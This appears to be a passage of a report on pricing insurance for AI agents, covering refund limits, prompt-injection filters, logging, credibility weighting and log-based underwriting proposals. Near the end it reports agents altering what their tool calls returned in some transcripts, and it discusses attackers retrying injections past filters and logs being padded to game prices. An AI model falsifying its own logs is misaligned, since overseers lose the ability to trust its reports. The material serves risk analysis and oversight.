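The last two numbers must describe the failures that get past the control. If a filter stops only clumsy attacks, the skilled ones that remain may each cause a larger loss, so stopping 90 percent of attacks may remove much less than 90 percent of the loss.

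Data on driverless cars suggest that few incidents may turn into claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counts 648 crashes of Waymo cars in about 116 million miles, or more than five per million. An earlier study that Jang cites found 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million. Together, these figures suggest roughly one claim for every thirteen crashes, although they cover different periods and the crash reports include every collision, whoever was at fault.

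*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for the payment on a loss of size *S*:

payment = *a* × (1 − *ρ*) × min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

*D* is the deductible, *C* is a cap, and *ρ* is the share the policyholder keeps. The factor *a* runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the parties can verify the loss and trace it to the agent. For a $600,000 data leak with a $1,000 deductible, a $500,000 cap, a 10 percent share for the policyholder and an *a* of 0.8, the insurer would expect to pay $360,000.

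### A spending limit on refunds

Suppose the shop sets a limit of $100 per refund in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it. The agent can still approve a $500 refund by mistake, so the limit reduces the cost of failures but not their number. Evidence of the limit is easy to get because a tester can send the payment system a request for $101 and check that it fails, and the shop can show who has permission to change the setting.

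In the earlier example, this limit saved the shop $16,000 a year on unauthorised payments. With a $1,000 deductible, the insurer saves nothing, because each payment was too small to claim for. It therefore has no reason to offer a discount for preventing them.

Many small payments that count as one loss are a greater risk to the insurer. If someone posts a trick online and 5,000 people each use it to take $100, the shop loses $500,000 even though the limit works as intended. A further limit of $20,000 a day on automatic refunds would hold the loss to $60,000 over a three-day weekend. An underwriter should therefore ask about the daily total as well as the largest single refund.

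A limit also has to stay switched on. Cyber-risk analysts have a method for this called FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which expresses risk as the frequency and monetary impact of loss events, as *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) explains. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* extends the method to controls. The institute promotes FAIR and licenses this extension for commercial use. For a control that either works fully or not at all, it estimates the share of time the control works as

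(1 − *f*/365)ᵈ

where *f* is the number of times a year the control goes wrong and *d* is the number of days each fault lasts. If employees switch off the refund limit twice a year and nobody notices for 45 days, the limit works about 78 percent of the time. If someone checks it every week, a fault lasts three or four days on average, and the figure rises to 98 percent. The shop could make the limit much more valuable simply by checking it more often.

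### A filter for malicious instructions

A filter reads incoming messages and blocks attempts to take over the agent. The vendor can measure its effect by sending the same attacks with the filter on and off. But the result overstates the benefit if attackers can keep trying.

Suppose one malicious message in twenty succeeds without the filter, and the filter stops 90 percent of those that would have succeeded. If attempts are independent, the reduction in successful attackers depends on their patience:

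| Attempts per attacker | Attackers who succeed without the filter | Attackers who succeed with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 60% |

The underwriter also has to know what share of losses begin with a malicious message. The refund agent in the earlier example had a one in ten chance each year of a $600,000 leak, which is an expected cost of $60,000 a year. If all leaks began with a malicious message and the filter reduced them by 85 percent, the expected cost would fall to $9,000. If half of them came from ordinary software faults instead, it would fall only to $34,500. The underwriter can't learn this share from tests of the filter, but breach investigators and cyber insurers know how past leaks began and could supply a rough figure.

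Under the policy terms in the payment example, the insurer would pay $360,000 of a $600,000 leak, so it would get about 60 percent of the saving from the filter. The filter is therefore worth more to the insurer than the refund limit, even though the filter's effect is less certain.

Trout and colleagues mention CaMeL, a defence that separates the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so it does not rely on recognising attacks. They recommend pricing such guarantees differently from filters that a creative attacker can get around. Filters also block some honest customers. This hurts the shop, which may loosen the filter in response to complaints. The underwriter therefore needs to know which filter setting the testers used and whether the shop still uses it.

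### Complete logging

A log does not stop failures by itself. In the FAIR Institute's model, detecting an event requires a record of it, a person or system to review that record, and the ability to tell abnormal activity from normal.

If a fault makes the refund agent overpay by $200 an hour, having an employee who can recognise the fault read the logs every day limits the loss to $4,800, compared with $33,600 for a weekly review. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* similarly treats a trace of an agent's reasoning as a way to shorten detection and containment times, and so reduce losses.

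The value of a log depends on how long a failure could go unnoticed. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for poor visibility to its risk score. The penalty is negligible for a simulated banking agent because the model covers only three quarters of a second, but it is the largest part of the score in hospital cases covering a 12-hour shift.

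Logs can also make disputes cheaper. If a customer says the agent promised a refund, the shop can look up the conversation instead of paying lawyers. Suppose ten claims a year each cost $2,000 to investigate, and good logs reduce this to $500. The insurer saves $15,000 a year even if the agent fails as often as before.

But the same logs could increase what the insurer pays, because better evidence raises *a* in the payment formula. If the shop could previously prove seven of ten genuine $5,000 losses and can now prove all ten, payments rise from $35,000 to $50,000, which cancels the saving on investigations. Logs may also help the insurer identify false claims, which would lower payments. Claims adjusters could estimate the net effect by comparing closed claims with and without complete logs. Until they do, an insurer might reasonably make logging a condition of cover without giving a discount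 for it.

### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula that brings these effects together:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

| Term | What it represents | Where the number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of an incident | Incident records and the cost of similar human mistakes, with red teaming for the upper end |
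| Probability | The chance of an incident per unit of exposure | Performance evaluations, until enough claims exist |
| Exposure | How much the deployer uses the agent | Calls to the model or the amount of text it processes; revenue is a cruder substitute |
| System specification | An adjustment for the agent's design and safeguards | Inspection of the system |
| Sector | An adjustment for the industry | Higher for financial services than for managing a shop's stock |
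| Accumulation loading | An addition for causes that could hit many policyholders at once | Catastrophe models, where the uncertainty is greatest |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's own target |

Insurers commonly multiply factors to estimate claims. The actuarial textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) works through Singaporean car insurance data with a base rate of 0.167 claims a year. For a 40-year-old man with a seven-year-old car, the insurer multiplies the base rate by 1.173 for his sex, 0.553 for the car's age and 0.758 for his own age, which gives 0.082 claims a year. The textbook warns that the method assumes no serious interaction among the factors.

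The car insurer estimates all its factors together from 7,483 policies, so it can separate the effect of driver age from that of car age even if older drivers tend to own older cars. An insurer of agents has no such data and would have to set each factor by judgement, so it could easily count one control twice. Suppose the filter reduces expected losses from $100,000 to $40,000, and the testers measured the agent with the filter on, so the probability term already includes the filter's whole benefit. If the underwriter then takes 25 percent off under "system specification" because the agent has a filter, the estimate drops to $30,000, which is a quarter too low.

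A refund limit could cause the same error through the severity term, and deployment in financial services could raise both severity and the sector factor. Karim and colleagues make the related point that analysts must model overlapping controls jointly. One remedy is to use the system specification factor only for features the tests could not measure, such as how quickly the vendor repairs faults.

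The formula also leaves out expenses. Suppose expected losses are $75,000, the insurer wants a 10 percent profit, and commissions and administration take 20 percent of the premium. Dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of about $83,000, and the insurer would lose about $8,000 after paying losses and expenses. It should divide by 0.7 to cover both profit and expenses, which gives about $107,000. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies buying AI cover, does include a charge for expenses in its premium, along with expected loss and a charge for severe losses.

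Trout and colleagues offer their formula only as a sketch, and these gaps in it are easy to fill. A harder problem is that a factor applied to the whole premium also changes the price of covering losses that the control doesn't affect.

### What a control does to the premium

A travel agency pays larger refunds than the clothing shop. In this invented example, its AI agent handles a million conversations a year and fails in one of every 20,000, or 50 times. A fifth of these failures lead to a claim, and the insurer pays $5,000 on each of the 10 claims, or $50,000 a year. There is also a 0.5 percent chance each year of a $5 million event, such as the theft of every customer's passport details. This adds $25,000, for an expected loss of $75,000 a year.

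The agency now adds a control that prevents 80 percent of the ordinary failures but does nothing about the rare event. Ordinary claims fall to $10,000, and the total expected loss falls to $35,000. If 30 percent of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium falls by 53 percent, from about $107,000 to $50,000.

The reduction equals the control's effectiveness multiplied by the share of the expected loss it acts on, here 80 percent of two thirds. The rare event's probability therefore matters a great deal:

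| Yearly chance of the $5 million event | Premium without the control | Premium with the control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $79,000 | $21,000 | 73% |
| 0.5% | $107,000 | $50,000 | 53% |
| 1% | $143,000 | $86,000 | 40% |
| 2% | $214,000 | $157,000 | 27% |

The control saves the same $57,000 in every row, but the percentage discount ranges from 27% to 73%. An underwriter has little evidence for choosing among these rows. An insurer that advertises a fixed percentage discount for a control is also guessing about the losses that the control does not affect.

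If the insurer put the rare event into the formula as a multiplier, it would seriously underestimate the expected loss with the control in place. Before the agency added the control, the rare event increased the expected loss from $50,000 to $75,000, so the insurer might represent it as a factor of 1.5. With the control, the formula would give an expected loss of 1.5 × $10,000, or $15,000, and a premium of about $21,000. The true expected loss is $35,000, because the control does not reduce the $25,000 expected loss from the rare event. The insurer should price each kind of loss separately and add the results.

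The share of failures that become claims is just as important, and nobody has measured it for agents. If one failure in thirteen led to a claim instead of one in five, the original premium would be about $63,000, or 41 percent lower, without any control.

The discount is smaller when fixed expenses are included, because some costs, such as reviewing the agent's tests, do not shrink with the premium. If the insurer spends a fixed $15,000 on the policy and needs another 16 percent of the premium for other expenses and profit, the starting premium is still $107,000. With the control, it falls to about $60,000, a reduction of 44 percent.

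Insurers also charge for the capital they hold against bad years. To include this charge, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* adds a fraction of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years to the loaded expected loss. For the travel agency, if the number of ordinary claims varies randomly around its average, the average loss in those years is about $582,000 without the control and $526,000 with it. The control reduces this loss by only about 10 percent because the rare event accounts for most of it. Adding a tenth of these amounts to the original premiums gives about $165,000 without the control and $103,000 with it, so the discount falls to 38 percent.

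### Combining tests with a few claims

After a year, the insurer will have a handful of claims as well as the test results. Too few claims exist to replace the tests, but they contain information that the tests lack. Actuaries combine such sources through *credibility weighting*:

estimate = *Z* × claims rate observed + (1 − *Z*) × rate expected beforehand

The weight *Z* is *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *n* is the observed exposure and *K* is the exposure at which the two sources count equally. *K* is large when claims are noisy and small when true rates vary widely between policyholders.

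Suppose tests and assumptions about claims led the insurer to expect the travel agency's original agent to cause ten ordinary claims per million conversations. The insurer trusts this estimate as much as it would trust two million conversations of real experience, so *K* is two million. In the first year, the agent handles a million conversations and causes four claims. *Z* is one third, and the new estimate is (⅓ × 4) + (⅔ × 10), or eight claims per million. The expected loss falls from $75,000 to $65,000, and the premium from $107,000 to about $93,000. Sixteen claims would have raised the estimate to 12 and the premium to about $121,000.

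*Bayesian updating* gives the same answer in this case. The insurer starts with a probability distribution for the claims rate and revises it as claims arrive. If it uses the usual gamma distribution and assumes that claims arrive at random, its initial belief is equivalent to having seen 20 claims in two million conversations. Adding four claims and another million conversations gives 24 claims in three million, or eight per million. The insurer can also use the full distribution to measure how uncertain the estimate is, which helps it set the loading.

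The difficult part is choosing *K*, because it expresses how far the insurer trusts the tests:

| Conversations the test-based estimate is worth (*K*) | Weight on the claims (*Z*) | New estimate, claims per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 2 million | 33% | 8.0 |
| 10 million | 9% | 9.5 |

An insurer with many policies could estimate *K* from the size of past errors in its test-based predictions. A new insurer has to choose *K* by judgement. The number of tests is a poor guide to *K*, since a million artificial conversations could all share the same unrealistic assumption.

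Jang applied credibility weighting to the Waymo crashes in four cities. Austin, with about 7 million miles, received a weight of 0.12 on its own record. Its estimated rate was therefore 6.1 crashes per million miles, close to the overall average of 5.6, although its own rate was 10.2. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, received a weight of 0.46. By these figures, a city would need about 56 million miles for its own record to count as much as the average, which suggests that an insurer might need a long record from a single deployer before giving its claims much weight.

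Jang also estimated crash rates for cities without data and calculated how the estimates would change with different numbers of crashes in the first million miles. Miami's estimate started at 0.68 crashes per million miles and would fall to 0.30 after no crashes or rise to 2.13 after three. Denver's started at 0.98 with less uncertainty, so the same outcomes would move it only to 0.65 or 1.76. The starting estimates look too low, since even the safest of the four cities with data had 2.9 crashes per million miles. The example is therefore more useful for showing how updating works than for predicting crashes in Miami.

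A software update can change the risk overnight, so Jang's model gives each version of the driving software its own adjustment. An insurer of agents could use a simpler rule and give less weight to experience with an old version. If the travel agency changed its language model at the end of the first year, the insurer might give half weight to that year's million conversations and four claims. The estimate would then be 8.8 claims per million instead of eight.

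When the event is rare, a year without one changes the estimate little under either method. Suppose the insurer's 0.5 percent estimate is equivalent to having seen one $5 million event in 200 years of operating such agents. After another year without an event, the estimate is one in 201. Fifty similar agents each operating for a year without an event would lower it only to one in 250, and would lower it by less if the same cause could affect them all.

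### Attempts to connect the whole chain

Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership that underwriters need a measurable signal that tracks how often losses occur and how much they cost, and that works across many policies. "I haven't seen a public demonstration of this chain from signal to pricing," Proeve writes. A hallucination rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the job, so it is harder to agree on than a weather station reading that triggers a payment for storm damage.

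The published work supports Proeve, although several groups have connected some of the links between a technical control and expected loss. The FAIR Institute works through the full calculation, from a control to dollars, in a cybersecurity example with made-up numbers. A company has a 10 percent chance each year of a $10 million breach through its website. It adds a firewall that stops every attack when it works, but that fails twice a year for 45 days. The chance of a breach falls to about 2 percent, so the firewall reduces expected loss by about $800,000 a year. The institute accepts that analysts will often need expert estimates because companies rarely record how often their controls fail.

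The method has not yet produced such a calculation for agents. *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, by Wan, who co-chairs the institute's Sydney chapter, discusses agents that approve credit at a shop's checkout but gives no figures. Wan points out that an agent's errors are harder to identify than a firewall's. An agent weighs many inputs, so no fixed rule determines when its decision is wrong, and people may simply disagree with it.

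Karim and colleagues quantify the risk from a simulated banking agent that reads a corrupted loan document. The error spreads through the agent's reasoning into the bank's other systems. The controls reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure within the modelled period from about 30 to 22 percent. Weakening the agent's ability to detect problems raises the risk score more than weakening any other control. The final score of 966,412 is not an amount of money, because the researchers have not calibrated it to losses. It can help compare two designs, but an underwriter cannot use it to set a premium.

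Other researchers have tried to derive probabilities from test results. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gave experts results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities. They consider the approach promising but stress that a model's capabilities are only indicators of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break a scenario into causal steps and assign a probability to each, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models attacks by people who use AI. An underwriter could use the step-by-step approach for the refund agent, but not the probabilities, because a more capable model makes a hacker more dangerous but may make a refund agent more reliable.

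Other work also lacks an established way to convert harm into financial loss. Users of *CENTRY* (2026), a method for continually updating estimates of AI risk, must define harm and decide how much is acceptable before they can act on its ratings. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* includes premiums, deductibles and claims, but it converts simulated task failures into company losses using a scaling number that the researchers chose. Kovrr's *Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions* advertises software that calculates the frequency and cost of AI incidents and identifies which controls reduce modelled losses most. Because Kovrr sells this software, buyers should ask how its predictions compare with claims that insurers have paid.

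Proeve thinks neither insurers nor their customers can fill the gap alone. Policyholders fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look for weaknesses, since they may be sued if they find one and do nothing about it. Proeve would put an independent body between them, as a rating agency stands between borrower and lender. The history of credit ratings suggests, though, that it would matter who pays this body.

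With shared data, an insurer could check the part of the chain that concerns ordinary failures fairly soon. Suppose it covers ten agents like the travel agency's with the control and ten without, all doing similar work. If the example's numbers were right, the first ten would produce about 20 ordinary claims in a year and the others 100, a gap too large to be due to chance. Checking a control against the $5 million event would be much harder. If the control halved the probability of that event, a thousand agents with it would have two or three such events a year, compared with about five for a thousand without it, and chance alone could easily hide the difference.

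## Can prices be based on an agent's action logs?

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing insurance from an agent's action log, a method it calls *trace-economic underwriting*. Its authors work at two universities, not for an insurer or certifier.

Under this proposal, the insurer covers one monitored task rather than a model or a product. An agent in a defined role does the task for a particular customer. The role specifies the kind of work and limits the agent's permissions, since the same model carries different risks in different jobs.

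### From a log to a premium

Software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It follows fixed rules that look for known commands and terms, so no language model judges the log. It then gives each action five scores:

- **Irreversibility** runs from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. A completed payment gets 0.9.
- **Reach** reflects how many files, records or outside parties the action affects.
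- **Uncertainty** reflects how likely the agent would be to choose differently if it tried again.
- **Position** is how far through the task the action comes.
- **Attribution** is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.

The software combines them as follows:

action score = irreversibility × (*w*₁ × σ(reach) + *w*₂ × uncertainty + *w*₃ × position + *w*₄ × attribution)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the type of task. Attribution gets half the weight in financial tasks, and reach gets the most weight in coding tasks. The rest of the formula is multiplied by irreversibility, which is zero for an action that only reads data, so such an action scores zero.

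The score for the whole log is 0.6 times the average action score plus 0.4 times the average of the highest fifth. This stops a long run of harmless actions from hiding one dangerous one. By default, the chance of failure is σ(6 × log score − 3). The expected loss is then

expected loss = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × average of min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

where *p* is the chance of failure and *v* is the average attribution score. The rest is the payment formula from the previous section, with loss size *S*, deductible *D*, cap *C* and the policyholder's share *ρ*. The customer's assets and the type of task determine *S*. The premium adds the loadings described in the previous section, here written *θ* and *λ*:

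premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases

The paper works through a coding agent that repairs a program for reading dates and then converts a company's live database. The log has ten actions, of which eight only read data or run tests and score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081. The database conversion has an irreversibility of 0.90, a reach of 0.85, an uncertainty of 0.40, a position of 0.80 and an attribution of 0.90:

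1. The conversion's action score is 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621.
2. The average over ten actions is 0.070, so the log score is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290.
3. The chance of failure is σ(6 × 0.290 − 3), or 22.1 percent.
4. A failure would cost an assumed $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. The example leaves out the deductible, the cap and the attribution discount.
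5. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases is about $18,327. With *θ* at 0.05, *λ* at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one database job when an engineer could review it first for $80 (the paper's figure). The method can also pause the agent for such a review. In the example, it does so when the chance of failure exceeds 15 percent and the action is hard to reverse. The conversion meets both conditions.

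This result depends on an inconsistency in the paper. The highest fifth of ten actions is two, but the example uses only the worst one. Using both lowers the chance of failure to 13 percent and the expected loss to about $3,800, and the agent continues without a pause.

The default formula would also badly overprice the refund agent. Suppose the agent reads a message, an order and the returns policy, pays a refund and emails the customer. With the paper's irreversibility values, its weights for support work and moderate guesses for the other scores, the formula gives a roughly one in three chance of failure. The refund agent in the earlier example made 40 unauthorised payments in a million conversations. The researchers say that insurers must refit the formula's two numbers, 6 and −3, for each type of work. That requires logs with known outcomes, and a great many of them when failures are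 this rare.

An insurer also has to quote a price before the task begins, when there is no log. The paper suggests starting from a standard price for the type of task, then adjusting it as the agent works, in proportion to the estimated chance of failure. In the database example, the price would rise almost fivefold. A shop with a million conversations a year would find it hard to budget for such changes, and would probably prefer an annual premium based on last year's logs.

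### How much of the result is built in

The main experiment simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, with average assets ranging from $2,000 to $250,000. A single flat price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on the logs.

The appendix shows that the simulation made this result very likely. For each task, the program drew a hidden chance of failure. It generated the log's scores from that number with a little random noise, then calculated the "true" loss by multiplying the same number by an assumed cost. The scores were therefore closely tied to the loss from the start. For a related simulation of premium formulas, the paper acknowledges that the risk scores are correlated with the truth "by construction".

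The paper also reports that flat pricing makes low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and gives financial customers a subsidy of up to $55,000. These figures follow from its assumed expected losses of $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. These losses average about $19,900, and the reported overpayments and subsidy are the differences between each loss and that average. An insurer could remove them by asking what job the agent does, without reading its logs.

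The researchers then attached hypothetical customers and assets to 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a public collection of coding-agent runs. A log-based rule that paused the agent when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review interrupted 18.8 percent of tasks and cut the average of the worst 5 percent of losses by 72 percent, to $3,069. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database command and financial action interrupted 25.7 percent of tasks and left that average at $5,018. The average under the log-based rule was therefore about 39 percent lower than under the simpler one.

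Nobody paused an agent in these runs. The researchers assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent, and they used the same loss estimates to choose which tasks to pause and to measure the benefit. In another test on these logs, they left out one type of customer when setting prices, then applied the prices to that type. Pricing errors were 69 to 99.6 percent lower than with a flat price, but the losses again came from the paper's own rules.

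The expert audit covered 300 of the coding logs. A second expert reviewed a sheet of labels already filled in and accepted 295 of them unchanged. People tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown, so this is weaker evidence than 295 matches between experts working separately. The sample also deliberately included all the logs rated high or low risk. The reviewers marked the explanation of the loss as fully right in 53.7 percent of cases and at least partly right in all of them. The audit supports the claim that the labels are understandable and directionally sensible. The paper acknowledges that the audit could not check the dollar amounts, because no one had paid a claim on any of these tasks.

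The most independent test was whether the scores could separate failed coding runs from successful ones in 5,000 real logs. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The paper's model had an AUC of 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls.

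The log score alone had an AUC of 0.548, barely better than chance. According to the paper, the better model, with an AUC of 0.637, differs only in passing this score through the two-number formula for the chance of failure. But that formula either keeps or reverses the order of the runs, so it cannot raise the AUC from 0.548 to 0.637. The better model must use something else from the logs. Until the researchers explain what, 0.548 is the safer guide to how well the published score works.

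A failed coding task is also not an insurance claim, and the scores may work less well for other kinds of tasks. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, logs with few actions could be the riskier ones, because some agents failed by being unable to act. The scores can also miss errors in what an agent writes or reads. If the refund agent promises 90 days for returns when the correct period is 30, its message has the same action class as a correct one. Reading the wrong customer's file scores zero, like any other reading, yet 93 percent of the 10,037 public cyber incidents that the researchers sorted by type of loss involved exposed private or secret data.

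Even an accurate score would not guarantee that premiums cover claims. In a separate simulation, premiums covered claims in 23.8 percent of trials with *λ* at 0.3 and in 79.8 percent with *λ* at 1, but the higher loading drove customers away. The paper also finds that failures shared by many customers do not average out, however well the insurer prices each one.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

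The paper's main theorem concerns how many logs an insurer needs. Let Δ be the improvement in squared pricing error from knowing the customer and the log as well as the product, if data were unlimited. With a limited number of logs, estimation errors eat into this gain. The theorem guarantees that some gain remains once the number of comparable logs exceeds a multiple of

*B*⁴ × *R*⁴ × *d* / Δ²

apart from logarithmic terms. *B* is the largest possible claim, *R* limits the size of the measurements taken from a log, and *d* is the number of those measurements. If Δ stays the same, doubling the largest claim multiplies the required number of logs by sixteen.

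A defined role limits *d*. If the refund agent's tasks never exceed 50 actions and the insurer records 20 measurements for each action, *d* is at most 1,000. An unrestricted agent might use any tool for any length of time, so *d* has no limit, and the theorem gives no number of logs that is guaranteed to be enough.

A general-purpose agent may still be possible to price, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. An insurer could compress each log into a few summary numbers. But the researchers object that a claims adjuster could not check why a log fell into one price category instead of another, and the customer could not tell which activities the premium covered. They would therefore exclude open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves and agents that set new goals as they go.

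The theorem also assumes that the logs are independent and come from one unchanging process. A new model version changes that process, even for an agent with a narrow role. The paper recommends reassessing the risk after a major upgrade, so an insurer could be short of comparable logs several times a year.

### Contracts for single actions

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) instead describes a system that estimates what each action could cost before the agent takes it. The agent starts with a risk budget. When it proposes a refund, the software sets aside part of that budget, based on a cautious estimate of the possible loss. If the remaining budget is too small, the software takes a safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for an employee to approve. The language model cannot skip this step because it never holds the password to the payment system. The software also treats one refund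 split into five as a single refund, so the agent cannot get around a spending cap by splitting it.

Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), explains that the price reflects the difference between taking the action and taking the safe alternative.

Chen tested the system on five simulated customer-service cases, counting wrongly refused requests as losses too. The results show what each level of freedom cost. The middle column gives more weight to riskier actions:

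| Control | Share of the agent's actions allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap | 75% | $287 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |

The budget of 700 allowed slightly more than the fixed cap, with about half the loss. The comparison used five invented cases, so it shows only that the idea can work. Like the log score, the system charges nothing for reading data, although a data leak made up 60 percent of the expected loss in the original refund agent example. Chen leaves the pricing of privacy losses to future work.

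*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard contract for jobs that agents do for a fee. A third party holds the fee until someone confirms that the agent has done the work. If the agent must handle the client's money, an underwriter can insure it, and the agent's provider may have to post collateral. Two authors work for t54.ai, which hosts the standard's software, and another works for Virtuals, which has its own system for transactions between agents.

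The standard contains no premium formula and leaves pricing to others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* criticises a premium in the standard's style because it would charge about $3,732 for the database job, less than the expected loss of $6,453. That criticism therefore applies to the researchers' version of the standard.

Under a third kind of contract, the log determines whether a claim is paid. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which the provider promises, for example, that its agent will never pay a refund above $100. The provider backs the promise with a deposit held by a program on a blockchain. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the log shows a violation, or the provider fails to produce a matching log within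 three days, the user receives a fixed payment.

Despite its name, this is closer to a guarantee than to insurance, because the money comes from the provider's own deposit rather than from a pool of policyholders. The researchers have not worked out how to price it. They also point out that a provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real users make claims.

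Their experiments measured how much a log reveals. Across three sets of test tasks, ordinary logs exposed at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. They did so in only 16 to 19 percent of such runs in the customer-service tasks, which most resemble the refund agent's work. Many violations depended on whether a customer had agreed to something, and the agreement was hard to pick out of ordinary conversation. When the researchers made the agents record such permissions in a fixed format, detection in these tasks rose to between 58 and 63 percent.

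### Logs compared with certificates

| | Certificate | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | New tests every three months at best | A record of each action as it happens, but nothing before launch |
| Privacy | The insurer needs few details about customers | Logs may contain messages, addresses and orders |
| Cost | Weeks of preparation and auditing, repeated each year | Recording is cheap, but linking logs to losses is not |
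| Manipulation | The vendor chooses which version and settings to submit | The vendor can omit, alter, relabel or pad actions |

Logs are more up to date than certificates, which matters a lot for moral hazard. If the shop raises its refund cap the day after an audit, the next set of logs should show larger payments, while the certificate stays the same. Trout and colleagues similarly want underwriters to move from annual questionnaires towards continuous data.

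Recording an agent's actions adds little delay or expense. Hua and colleagues measured a delay of less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, including the signatures that make later changes detectable, and a blockchain fee of less than one cent per session. Finding out which logged actions led to claims is expensive.

To protect privacy, their system leaves the log with the provider and publishes only a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. The verifier sees the contents only after a claim, which is enough to settle a dispute but not to set a price. Chen proposes keeping separate records for debugging, claims and pricing, each with its own rules on access and storage. A shop could then give its insurer the type and amount of each refund without sharing the customer's messages.

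The agent, as well as the vendor, can manipulate logs. METR, cited by Hua and colleagues, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed. As with AERF's signed records, signing a log does not ensure that its entries are true.

A vendor could also lower its price without falsifying anything. Under the rule that averages the highest fifth of action scores, adding ten pointless reads to the database log would reduce the calculated chance of failure from 13 to 8 percent. An insurer could prevent this by using only the worst action's score, as the paper's example does, or by ignoring reads.

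Certificates could make logs more trustworthy. The blockchain scheme assumes that the provider has installed the recording software correctly and that the agent cannot bypass it. An auditor could check both, perhaps by making a few test payments and looking for them in the log. These checks are narrower than judging whether the whole agent is safe, and they have clear right answers.

### Usage data from model providers

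The insurer can also get data from companies other than the shop. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers partner with cloud companies and language model developers, which already hold much of the relevant data. They compare this to *telematics* in motor insurance, where a device or phone app reports how someone drives. They expect frequent audits to come first and these partnerships later, as happened in cyber insurance.

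| Data from the provider | Possible use for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Number of calls to the model and amount of text | Measure exposure |
| Model version | Check whether earlier test results still apply |
| Filter settings and blocked requests | Confirm that a filter that earned a discount is still on |
| Tool-call patterns | See how often the agent asks to pay refunds and whether employees still approve them |
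| General topics of the agent's answers | Notice if it starts doing other work, such as giving financial advice |

The first row is the easiest to put into a price. Suppose two shops have the same revenue, but one shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a year and the other's handles 1.9 million. At 10 cents of expected loss per conversation, as in the original example, their expected losses are $10,000 and $190,000. An insurer that judged exposure by revenue might assume $100,000 for each. Usage data would correct this, but the insurer should not scale the whole premium by conversations, because the cost of a data leak probably depends more on how many customer records the shop holds.

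A model provider also sees only part of what happens. It can see the model's request to pay $500, but if the shop's payment system refuses, the provider may learn of it only if the shop's software reports the result to the model. It would not know whether the customer later returned the money or sued. The provider may also have reasons to share its data selectively, since the data could show that a fault in its model caused the loss. An insurer would still need records from the shop to connect usage with claims.

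Experience in motor insurance suggests that customers may resist sharing their logs. In Insurance Business' *Telematics has a trust problem, and it isn't the technology* (2026), Bill Powers, head of the telematics company CMT, says that drivers readily share their location with food apps but object when an insurer wants to score them. A shop has more at stake than a driver, because its logs contain other people's data and might help an insurer refuse a claim. Insurers could offer a discount for sharing, though the shops that accept may be those with the safest agents.

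It is also uncertain whether monitoring makes people more careful. *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour* (Swift, 2026) reports that senior motor underwriters disagreed about how much monitoring affects driving. A shop could respond to a price based on usage by capping refunds or by sending fewer conversations to the agent. To encourage the cap, the insurer would have to charge for large refunds separately from the number of conversations.

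## What can certification show about many agents failing together?

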